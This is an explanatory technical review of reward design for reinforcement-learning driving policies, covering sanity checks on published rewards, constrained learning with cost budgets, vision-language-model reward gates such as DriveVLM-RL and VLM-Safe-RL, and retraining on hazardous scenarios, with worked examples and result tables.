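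| Collisions only | 0.45 km/h | 0% | 0.07 | 0.29 km/h |
| Weighted sum of collisions, speed, lane position and smooth steering | 24.32 km/h | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 km/h |
| Smooth driving | 14.78 km/h | 40% | 0.60 | 6.05 km/h |
| Progress, arrival and overtaking, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 11.53 km/h | 0% | 0.67 | 7.07 km/h |

The collision-only reward was −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so a car could achieve the highest possible return, zero, by never moving. The trained car travelled an average of 1.5 metres. It also had the fewest collisions of the four, so it would have ranked safest on collision counts alone.

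With the weighted sum, the car started moving but hit something in about half of its episodes. Rewarding progress doesn't guarantee useful driving either. The policy in the last row completed no routes, and its speed varied widely between training runs.

### Sanity checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail and had to contact the researchers for information missing from nine of them. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

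| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a driving style instead of measuring results? | 13 of the 19 rewards clearly did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Can the policy exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, perhaps because designers had already removed them |
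| Is an important result missing? | For example, passenger comfort |
| Does it count the same result twice? | For example, a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper describe the whole task? | Only 1 of the 10 did |

The first check is for reward shaping, which means adding hints about how to drive to the reward. CARLA's original reward, for example, penalised overlap with the oncoming lane. This penalty is usually sensible, but it also discourages a car from giving a cyclist plenty of room when passing. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping such hints separate from the true reward, so researchers can see whether the hints change which policy is best.

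The third check converts each reward's indifference point into kilometres per collision, assuming that a failed trip ends halfway. At the indifference point in the example with 10 and −20 points, the car completes two trips for every crash, which on a one-kilometre route means one collision every 2.5 kilometres. The strictest reward examined allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as the paper's estimate for drunk teenage drivers. That estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

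Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found that the main problems remained. Most of the rewards they reviewed added their terms together, and none adapted to context such as weather or road type. The only validation method they found was the list of eight checks, which is hard to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

Computers could do part of this work. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing all the terms of a reward as one automaton, a formal model made of states and transitions. A program can then check the reward before training and could, in principle, search for a sequence of events in which crashing scores higher than waiting. The check would cover only situations that the model includes.

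### Adding and multiplying reward terms

When a reward adds its terms, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose speed and safety each receive a score from 0 to 1:

| Behaviour | Speed | Safety | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 80% speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Keeping a safe gap | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
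| Standing still | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

With equal weights, keeping a safe gap scores highest, but when speed has 80% of the weight, tailgating scores highest. Both weightings also reward the car for standing still.

Multiplying the scores removes these two problems in the example, because a score near zero on either term lowers the whole reward. A product of such scores is never negative, so waiting can't accumulate negative reward that makes crashing worthwhile.

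Multiplying reward terms also has weaknesses. When the car is stopped at a red light, its speed score is zero, so the reward is zero whether it stopped smoothly or ended up half a metre from a pedestrian. The designer can avoid this by lowering the target speed when the car should stop. The product also shrinks as terms are added. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, and if several scores start near zero, improving one of them barely changes the reward.

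A third option is to rank the aims strictly. The policy first narrows its choice to actions that are safe enough, then picks among those according to traffic rules, and considers comfort last. This removes the weights, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that the designer still has to set a threshold for each aim by hand, and that the ranking can't treat two aims as equally important.

### Penalties that depend on speed or victim

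A flat crash penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, so it gives the policy no incentive to brake once a crash is unavoidable. One formula in the 2024 review makes the penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed at impact. With this formula, braking from 6 m/s to 2 m/s before the collision cuts the penalty by 88%.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, used a gentler version, proportional to

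0.5 + 0.5v/v_max,

with a maximum speed of 6 m/s. The same braking reduces this penalty by only a third. In return, even the slightest contact costs half as much as a full-speed crash, so the policy still has a strong reason to avoid it.

Other rewards vary the collision penalty according to who or what is hit. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gave 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. A car that had to choose between hitting another vehicle and driving onto an empty verge would therefore lose fewer points by hitting the vehicle. Counting only the points given at the end of a trip, the car's average score would be positive even if it hit a pedestrian on 62% of its trips and arrived on the rest. Li and Okhrin set a separate limit on risk, so their policy did not depend on these penalties alone.

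A risk term gives the policy feedback earlier than a crash penalty, which arrives only after the mistake. In their 2025 reward, Abouelazm and colleagues surround other road users with a penalty zone whose size depends partly on the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For crossing traffic, they use the time to collision (TTC). That penalty, before weighting, is 0 at seven seconds or more, about 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. They also keep a high weight on progress, because too low a weight could teach the car never to move.

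They trained Q-learning policies at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA and tested them at three new junctions:

| Traffic density | Reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Without the risk term | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Half | With the risk term | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Full | Without the risk term | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Full | With the risk term | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

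The risk term prevented many collisions, but the car left the road more often. In full traffic, the collision rate fell by 24 percentage points, while the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road fell by only 11, so in some trips the car may have left the road instead of colliding. The car still crashed on nearly 39% of its trips through a busy junction, which is far too often for it to be usable.

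### Setting a cost budget

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps unsafe events out of the reward and records them as a separate cost. Let J_R be the expected return of a policy, J_C its expected total cost per episode, and d the cost budget. The task is to

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d.

A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as an adjustable price on cost. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C, and updates the price with

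λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose each crash has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 crashes per trip, the multiplier λ is 2 and η is 5. In a batch of 1,000 trips the car crashes 300 times, so the average cost is 0.3. The multiplier rises to 2 + 5(0.3 − 0.1) = 3, and each crash now takes three points off the score instead of two. If the car crashes 50 times in the next 1,000 trips, the multiplier falls to 3 + 5(0.05 − 0.1) = 2.75.

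The advantage is that the designer chooses a crash rate directly, and training finds the matching penalty. But the multiplier doesn't solve the parked-car problem, because a car that never moves meets any budget. Suppose arriving earns 10 points and the car crashes on 5% of its trips. Driving then scores higher than staying parked only while λ is below 190. With a budget of one crash in 10,000 trips, λ could pass 190 long before the policy has learned to drive that safely. Once the car stops moving, each update lowers λ by 0.0005, so it takes 2,000 updates to fall by one point.

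### Why an average can hide a disaster

A budget on expected cost limits only the average. Suppose one policy scrapes another car on one trip in ten, at a cost of 1 each time. A second policy drives perfectly except on one trip in 1,000, when it causes a crash with a cost of 100. Both average 0.1 per trip, so both meet a budget of 0.1. Averaging also allows a policy to be dangerous near schools if it is safe enough elsewhere.

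A designer could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, which would be 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. But if the cost counts every collision as 1, a minor collision still counts as much toward this limit as a severe one, so the cost itself has to reflect severity.

Li and Okhrin calculated risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. Harm to road user A depends on

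Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed,

where m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, this value is 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. The cost combined the average risk to everyone involved, how unequally the risk was shared, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. The last part makes rare disasters count for more, although the budget still applies to an average.

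During training, the cost was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. Li and Okhrin therefore had the algorithm replay the records its estimates had predicted worst. Only the full system met the cost limit of 1.0 in training. Versions without this replay method or without a memory of earlier observations did not.

In tests on 75 recorded traffic scenes, the average risk to other road users was 0.398 for a policy trained without the cost and 0.158 for one trained with the cost as part of the reward. With a multiplier, the full system reduced the risk to 0.099 at a cost limit of 1.0 and 0.071 at a limit of 0.6. In the version without memory, however, the risk was higher at the stricter limit of 0.6 (0.213) than at 1.0 (0.166).

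These figures measure predicted risk using the same kind of formula that guided training, so they don't show how many collisions the policy would prevent. They also varied greatly between scenes.

### Giving the policy a warning of future cost

Predicting when violations are likely might help a policy meet its budget. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested this idea in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (December 2025), using recorded scenes from Waymo and nuPlan. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remained before the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead. The network outputs a probability for each two-step interval, and the policy receives these probabilities alongside its normal observation.

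The labels come from the policy's own driving. After each drive, a program works backwards from any violation and records how far away the violation was at every earlier step. The policy receives the prediction only as extra information. The prediction isn't a gate, because it doesn't block actions or change the reward.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the predictions to five constrained learning algorithms and tested each on 1,000 new scenes from the dataset it had trained on. The table shows results without and with the predictions:

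| Algorithm | Waymo: average cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: average cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

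Cost fell for four of the five algorithms on Waymo scenes, but on nuPlan it more than doubled for two of them. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. Predictions of danger can therefore help, but their value depends heavily on the learning algorithm and the traffic.

Costs also varied widely between scenes. For PPO with a multiplier and predictions, the average cost on Waymo scenes was 1.54 and the standard deviation was 7.13. Since cost can't be negative, a few scenes must have had very high costs. Replaying the human drivers' recorded movements gave an average cost of only 0.16.

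The predictions made some policies less sensitive to sensor noise. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya disturbed the simulated laser readings, CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 without the predictions, but stayed below 3 with them. But the second network has to run in the car, and it took 52 milliseconds per prediction, which is too slow for a controller that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

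### How reward terms change what a network attends to

Rewards can also affect which parts of a scene a network uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, June 2026) compared three driving networks with the same design and training data. Each network distributes attention weights totalling 100% across 280 pieces of information about the ego vehicle, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the route.

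The basic reward subtracted one point each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. The middle version also gave 0.2 points for making progress and subtracted 0.2 for leaving the planned route. The full version added terms for comfort and speeding, plus a penalty of

0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5),

which starts when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds and reaches 0.1 at 0.75 seconds.

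| Reward | Accuracy on the benchmark | Attention to the route | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.73% | 7.1% | not compared |
| Middle | 97.26% | 33.5% | 4.2% |
| Full | 97.44% | 16.4% | 5.6% |

All three rewards led to almost the same accuracy but quite different distributions of attention. The network trained without a reward for following the route gave the route little weight. Adding the TTC penalty and the other terms of the full reward shifted attention from the route towards the road and other road users.

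In 16 of 26 suitable scenes, the network trained with the full reward gave more attention to other road users than the one trained with the middle reward, even during calm periods when no collision was near. In five scenes, the full-reward network's attention to other road users increased as danger rose, while the middle-reward network's decreased.

The evidence is limited because Benabdelouahad and colleagues analysed only one network per reward and tested the basic-reward network on just three scenes. The full reward also added three terms at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the TTC penalty. Attention weights aren't proof of what caused a driving decision, but they can help a designer find a reward term that isn't working as intended, for example if a network trained to keep its distance gives almost no weight to nearby cars.

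## Gates that change the training reward

Most of the rewards in the previous section use quantities that a program can calculate directly, such as speed, lane position and time to collision (TTC). These quantities can be the same for a pedestrian who is waiting at the kerb and one who is about to step off it. A vision-language model (VLM) might tell the two scenes apart, so several recent systems use one to score the driving during training. VLMs are slow and their scores are noisy, so these systems use a gate to control when, or how strongly, the scores affect the reward.

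### Scoring a scene with a sentence

The scores usually come from CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP was trained on images and their captions so that matching pairs have similar embeddings. The similarity, written sim below, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it lies between −1 and 1.

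A designer can therefore reward a car for scenes that resemble a description of safe driving, without writing a formula for safety. Huang and colleagues did this in VLM-RL, the predecessor of DriveVLM-RL, with two fixed sentences. The safe one is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the dangerous one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". DriveVLM-RL keeps this score and computes it from the top-down image:

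R_static = 0.5 sim(top-down image, safe sentence) − 0.5 sim(top-down image, dangerous sentence).

Neither sentence mentions pedestrians or cyclists, and a single image shows little about movement. DriveVLM-RL therefore adds a gated score for these cases.

### From a detected pedestrian to a lower speed

The gate runs an object detector, YOLOv8, on the front camera image. Its output g is 1 if the image contains at least one person, bicycle, motorcycle, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra or giraffe, and 0 otherwise.

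When g is 1, a VLM called Qwen3-VL receives the latest few camera frames and chooses one of ten descriptions, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" or "a cyclist is directly ahead on the road". CLIP then compares the current camera image with that description:

R_dynamic = g × [0.5 sim(camera image, safe sentence) − 0.5 sim(camera image, description)].

The program adds the two scores and rescales the sum. With the limits that Huang and colleagues give as an example, −0.1 and 0.2, this becomes

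R_norm = (R_static + R_dynamic + 0.1) / 0.3, limited to between 0 and 1.

R_norm then sets the speed at which the car earns full reward. If v is the car's speed and v_max its top speed,

v_desired = R_norm × v_max,

f_speed = max(0, 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_max).

The reward for the step is f_speed multiplied by scores for lane position, heading and stability. A collision replaces it with a large penalty.

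Suppose the top speed is 30 km/h and the car is travelling at 20 km/h when a pedestrian starts to cross. CLIP gives the top-down image a similarity of 0.30 with the safe sentence and 0.10 with the dangerous one. The camera image scores 0.14 with the safe sentence and 0.32 with the description of a crossing pedestrian. These similarities are invented, but they show how the formulas work:

| | Gate closed | Gate open |
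|---|---|---|
| R_static | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R_dynamic | 0 | −0.09 |
| R_norm | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Desired speed | 20 km/h | 11 km/h |
| f_speed at 20 km/h | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| f_speed at 11 km/h | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| f_speed when stopped | 0.33 | 0.63 |

With the gate open, slowing to 11 km/h scores highest, but stopping scores less than continuing at 20 km/h because the formula treats driving too slowly and too fast alike. The desired speed would reach zero only if R_dynamic fell to −0.20, more than twice as far below zero as in this frame. Any incentive to stop completely would have to come from the collision penalty and rewards later in the drive.

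The VLM labels only about one step per second, so the car doesn't wait for it. The program stores each step without a reward, a separate process adds the rewards later, and the learning algorithm mostly uses steps that have one. This suits an off-policy algorithm such as SAC, whereas PPO would have to pause until the rewards were ready.

### What the detector ignores

The detector responds only to object class, so a cyclist riding away on the far side of a park opens the gate just as a cyclist swerving into the lane does. In Huang and colleagues' sample drives, the gate was open in about 11% of frames in the quietest scene and 66% in the busiest.

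The VLM corrects some of this. If it estimates that every detected object is more than 50 metres away, the program uses the description "the road ahead is clear with no obstacles". R_dynamic then compares the image with two sentences that mean almost the same thing, so its value should be close to zero. The VLM can also distinguish a pedestrian who is crossing from one who is directly ahead. But none of the ten descriptions fits a pedestrian who is standing on the pavement or about to step out.

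Cars, vans and trucks never open the gate. Huang and colleagues leave conflicts between vehicles to R_static because they judge that the top-down image shows them well enough. Two of the ten descriptions cover roadworks and obstacles, but the detector's list includes neither, so under the published rule the program can use those descriptions only when a person, a two-wheeler or an animal is also in view.

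If the gate misses a type of hazard throughout training, the policy has to learn about it from R_static and collisions, because the finished car has neither the detector nor the VLM.

### Results in the training town

Huang and colleagues trained DriveVLM-RL in a small CARLA town with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. They then tested it on ten routes in the same town that it had not driven in training, and averaged the results over three training runs. They also retrained VLM-RL in the same traffic. The last two rows come from a separate experiment without a collision penalty:

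| System | Success | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 km/h | 14.38 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 km/h | 14.54 km/h |
| VLM-RL, no collision penalty | 40% | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h | 14.52 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL, no collision penalty | 50% | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h | 15.17 km/h |

With the usual penalty, DriveVLM-RL reached its destination more often than VLM-RL and hit things at much lower speed, but it collided twice as often. Episodes also end when the car gets stuck or leaves its lane. If each collision ended one drive, about 50% of VLM-RL's drives failed for those other reasons, compared with 23% of DriveVLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL's higher success rate therefore came from getting stuck or leaving the lane less often. During training, however, DriveVLM-RL collided less often than VLM-RL, with a collision rate of 19% compared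 with 41%.

The low average impact speed of 1.75 km/h comes from very few crashes. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 3.02 km/h, which is possible for three non-negative values only if one is about 5.2 km/h and the other two are close to zero. A run without collisions probably counts as zero, since Huang and colleagues list an impact speed of zero for other policies that never collided. Even 5.2 km/h is well below VLM-RL's average, so the difference may be real, but three runs are too few to establish its size.

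### Training without a collision penalty

The experiment without a penalty tests whether a policy can learn to drive safely from the VLM's scores alone. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and didn't end the episode. Hitting another vehicle also carried no direct penalty, but it ended the episode, so the car lost the rewards from the rest of the drive.

Over the whole of training, DriveVLM-RL hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists 476 times on average, compared with 608 times for VLM-RL and 556 for a policy whose reward covered only smooth driving. Huang and colleagues conclude that the VLM's scores gave these road users the strongest protection. But the number of collisions in DriveVLM-RL's three runs varied widely, and the policies also drove different distances. Dividing the collision rate at the end of training by the distance per episode gives a rough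 correction:

| Reward | Episodes with such a collision | Distance per episode | Such episodes per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth driving only | 32.7% | 1,390 m | 0.24 |
| VLM-RL | 33.7% | 1,024 m | 0.33 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 27.3% | 865 m | 0.32 |

Per kilometre, DriveVLM-RL was no safer for these road users than VLM-RL, and the policy trained only for smoothness hit them least often. However, that policy hit another vehicle in 81% of episodes, compared with 23% for DriveVLM-RL and 17% for VLM-RL.

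The low impact speed in the tests is better evidence that the VLM's scores help. DriveVLM-RL's average impact speed was 0.69 km/h without any collision penalty. Its car drove slightly faster overall than VLM-RL's, so slower driving doesn't explain the gentler impacts.

### Removing the gate

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and retrained it. Each changed version had only one training run:

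| Version | Success | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system (three runs) | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 km/h |
| No gate, VLM on every frame | 30% | 0.50 | 7.38 km/h |
| Top-down image instead of camera image in R_dynamic | 43% | 0.31 | 3.87 km/h |
| CLIP scores as the whole reward | 40% | 0.10 | 9.46 km/h |

Running the VLM on every frame made driving worse, and Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. On an empty road, the VLM may invent a danger, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear, and the reward then discourages normal driving. The extra work also delays the labels, so the policy learns from older records. Slowing training so that every label arrived on time would separate the two effects, but they don't report such a run.

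The result may also be partly due to chance. Between runs, the full system's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and its collision rate had a standard deviation of 0.26. If each run covered the ten routes once, those figures are consistent with runs that had zero, one and five collisions. In that case, a run could have collisions on half its routes even with the gate in place.

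The last row shows how much the ordinary driving terms contribute. With only the CLIP scores as its reward, the car had few collisions but completed fewer routes, and the collisions it did have were at high speed. Huang and colleagues explain that a nearly stationary car can keep the road looking clear, so it earns a good score without making progress.

### A gate that opens for unfamiliar scenes

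An object list isn't the only possible trigger. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, use a gate that opens when the top-down image looks unlike recent ones. The program keeps a store B of recent embeddings and calculates how far the current embedding, e, is from the nearest of them:

Δ = min ‖e − e′‖, over all e′ in B.

If Δ exceeds a threshold, a small VLM writes two new sentences, one describing the current hazard and the other the ideal outcome. CLIP scores every step against this pair until the scene changes enough to open the gate again.

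This gate can respond to hazards that were not listed in advance, such as a fallen load or a blocked road. But because it detects novelty rather than danger, it could open for a harmless change of street layout and stay closed for a familiar hazard, such as a pedestrian at a crossing the car has just seen. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold could miss hazards that develop slowly.

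DriveMind succeeded on 97% of test drives in the same CARLA town, compared with 93% for VLM-RL. Without the scores from the two sentences, success fell to 67% and impact speed rose from 0.01 to 1.66 km/h. This shows that the scores helped, but no version removed only the gate, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

VLM-RL's success rate was 93% in these tests but 40% in Huang and colleagues' tests, which also shows how much results depend on the traffic. Wasif and colleagues define their traffic levels only by the number of vehicles, whereas Huang and colleagues added pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. DriveMind's 97% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it drives better than DriveVLM-RL.

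### A gate that measures confidence

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a different kind of gate in VLM-Safe-RL. CLIP compares each image with four safe sentences and four dangerous ones, without an object detector or descriptions written by a VLM. In MetaDrive, the safe sentences include "the car is making safe forward progress along the road", and the dangerous ones include "the car is about to crash into another vehicle".

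Let u⁺ be the average similarity with the safe sentences and u⁻ the average with the dangerous ones. The gate is a weight, κ, that depends on the margin between them:

m = u⁺ − u⁻,

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The weight scales a bonus that the program adds to the task reward:

bonus = 0.1 × κ × (u⁺ + 1)/2.

The vertical bars in the formula for κ remove the sign. A scene that clearly resembles the dangerous sentences therefore receives the same weight as one that clearly resembles the safe ones:

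| Scene | u⁺ | u⁻ | κ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks safe | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.91 | 0.057 |
| Unclear | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks dangerous | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.91 | 0.055 |

The gate measures CLIP's confidence, meaning how clearly it separates the two groups of sentences, rather than how dangerous the scene is. In this example, the dangerous scene gets almost the full bonus and the unclear scene gets none.

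In practice, the gate rarely closed. Tetteh and Fleming sampled 2,400 frames from test videos, and every frame was closer to the safe sentences than to the dangerous ones. The median weight in the videos from the hardest MetaDrive setting was between 0.90 and 0.98. The agent therefore received a nearly constant bonus for each step of driving.

### Why the danger score barely changed the multiplier

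The similarity with the dangerous sentences affects training by another route. VLM-Safe-RL uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which normally follows J_C − d, the gap between average cost and the budget. Tetteh and Fleming replaced this gap with

(J_C − d) + 0.01(c − 0.5),

where c is the danger score, (u⁻ + 1)/2, averaged over a batch of driving.

In Tetteh and Fleming's racing tests, c averaged 0.624, so the added term was about 0.001. The cost gap was typically around 15, more than 10,000 times as large. When they recalculated the multiplier from the training records without the term, it changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

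A larger weight on the danger score wouldn't have made it an early warning. Each batch contains 20,000 steps, and averaging over them discards their order. A signal that rose two seconds before every crash would produce the same average as one that rose two seconds after.

### Fewer bad episodes in one setting, more in another

Tetteh and Fleming compared their system with PPO and an ordinary multiplier. They called an episode catastrophic if its total cost was more than four times the budget, regardless of the force of any impact. Three of the four tests are MetaDrive settings that differ in traffic density and map size. The fourth test, Bullet, has a small car that must reach a goal among obstacles.

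| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophic episodes, ordinary PPO | Catastrophic episodes, VLM-Safe-RL | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

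The improvement on Hard appeared in nine of ten matched pairs of runs, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same settings and five runs, the rate on Hard was 27.6%, only four percentage points below ordinary PPO. The MetaDrive test scenes also came from the same pool as the training scenes, so the results don't cover unfamiliar roads.

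Part of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. On Hard, 28.6% of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs. A nearly constant bonus could encourage this, because a car that takes longer to arrive collects it for more steps. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this explanation. The average task reward on Hard improved despite the passive episodes.

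The wording of the sentences seems to have mattered little. The catastrophic rate on Hard was 22.2% with a single pair of sentences, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", and 20.4% with more specific sentences about clear space and imminent collisions. Both rates are close to the original 19.4%, which makes it less likely that CLIP's recognition of particular dangers caused the improvement. But no version used a plain constant bonus, so the cause remains unknown. The tests also don't explain why the same system did worse on Easy.

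### Testing for a warning before contact

Tetteh and Fleming also tested directly whether CLIP's scores predict collisions. They recorded 180 episodes from each of two policies driving a simulated race car on a walled track with 200 barriers. For every step without contact, they checked whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (0.04 to 1.6 seconds). They calculated the AUC, the chance that a score is higher on a step that precedes contact than on one that doesn't.

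A signal that gave early warning of contact would have an AUC well above 0.5. All 96 AUCs for the gate weight, margin, safe score and danger score ranged from 0.149 to 0.497, whether the signals were used as recorded or adjusted for differences between episodes. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted contact better, with an AUC of 0.512 to 0.614.

An AUC far below 0.5 can still be informative, because a designer could treat a falling score as the warning. Tetteh and Fleming tested this by reversing the gate weight and adjusting for differences between episodes. The reversed weight reached an AUC of 0.629 for one policy at a range of 10 steps or fewer, but at most 0.581 at 20 and 40 steps, where they had set 0.60 as the minimum for evidence of anticipation. The danger score also hardly varied, averaging 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065, although the car hit barriers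 in some episodes.

The scores contained some information about contact already in progress. After the researchers adjusted the gate's settings to the recorded frames, its weight distinguished steps with contact from those without, with an AUC of 0.82 on one track and 0.78 on another. Under the original settings, the AUCs were 0.13 and 0.34, so the weight was usually lower during contact.

In this test, none of the policies completed any of the track's seven stages, so the recordings show a race car being driven poorly rather than normal traffic. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure warning times in MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

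### Whether the policy learns to anticipate danger

Huang and colleagues claim that DriveVLM-RL's policy learns to anticipate pedestrians and motorcycles that cut in, and doesn't merely react to collisions. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) also describes safe reinforcement learning with an unmodified VLM as anticipatory in its title. Tetteh and Fleming found no anticipation. The findings can both be correct, partly because the two systems differ so much:

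| | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate responds to | Any object on a list of 11 classes | A clear difference between two CLIP scores |
| Description of the danger | Chosen for each scene from several frames | Fixed sentences, one image at a time |
| Effect on the reward | Changes the desired speed | Adds a small, nearly constant bonus |
| Evidence on anticipation | Speed at impact | Scores before contact |

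Tetteh and Fleming measured whether a score changes before a collision, while Huang and colleagues inferred from gentle impacts that the policy had braked early. A policy can learn to brake early even if the reward contains no warning, because earlier braking leads to a higher return. So the lack of a warning in CLIP's scores doesn't prove that a policy can't anticipate a collision.

Gentle impacts don't prove that it can, either, because average speed at impact doesn't show why the car was moving slowly. The car may have braked in response to signs of danger, but it may also have learned to slow down near any pedestrian or cyclist, which the reward encourages whenever the gate is open. In some collisions, another road user may have run into a car that was already slow.

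The policy is unlikely to learn to predict what a pedestrian will do. The VLM receives several frames, but Huang and colleagues describe the policy's input as a single top-down image along with the car's controls, speed and route. A pedestrian standing at the kerb and one walking towards the road can look almost the same in that image. The VLM's judgement of movement can affect the reward, but the policy has little information with which to reproduce that judgement. It can still learn to slow down when a person is near the lane, which is useful caution.

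The most informative measurement would be to repeat Tetteh and Fleming's test with DriveVLM-RL's scores in CARLA and record when the car starts to brake. If R_dynamic falls before collisions and near misses, and the car then brakes, the claim of anticipation would be much stronger. If the car slows equally for pedestrians who step out and those who stay on the pavement, general caution would be the better explanation.

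Such a test would need the object detector as a comparison. For a signal that is either on or off,

AUC = 0.5 + (share of steps before a collision with the signal on − share of other steps with it on) / 2.

If the detector is on before every collision and for 66% of all other steps, as it might be in a busy street, its AUC is 0.67. That is above Tetteh and Fleming's minimum, even though the detector's only information about risk is whether a person, bike or animal is present. The VLM's descriptions would need a higher AUC than this to count as a separate warning.

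A retraining experiment could then show whether the descriptions affect the driving. One group of policies, with perhaps ten runs, would train with the full system. A second group of the same size would train with the same detector but a fixed reduction in desired speed whenever the gate opens. Similar collision rates and impact speeds in the two groups would mean that the detector and the lower speed account for most of the benefit, so the designer could leave out the VLM and train much faster.

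## Retraining on hazardous scenarios

A policy can also become safer by training on different scenarios, with no change to its gate or reward. Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic. If one episode in 1,000 contains a pedestrian who steps out late, 10,000 training episodes will include about ten such cases. Retraining on hazardous scenarios means finding situations that the policy handles badly and training it on them far more often than they would occur by chance.

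### The search and retraining loop

The program runs the policy, searches for scenarios in which it fails, retrains it on them, and repeats. A final test uses scenarios that played no part in the training:

```
policy = policy trained on ordinary scenarios
library = empty
for each generation:
    failures = search for scenarios in which policy
               crashes or nearly crashes
    add to library the failures that a good driver could survive
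    for each training episode:
        with probability q: draw a scenario from library
        otherwise: draw an ordinary scenario
        drive the scenario and update policy
test policy on ordinary and hazardous scenarios kept aside
```

*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replaying ordinary traffic, raising the difficulty in stages and training on attacks differ mainly in how they choose scenarios. All three can use the same learning algorithm.

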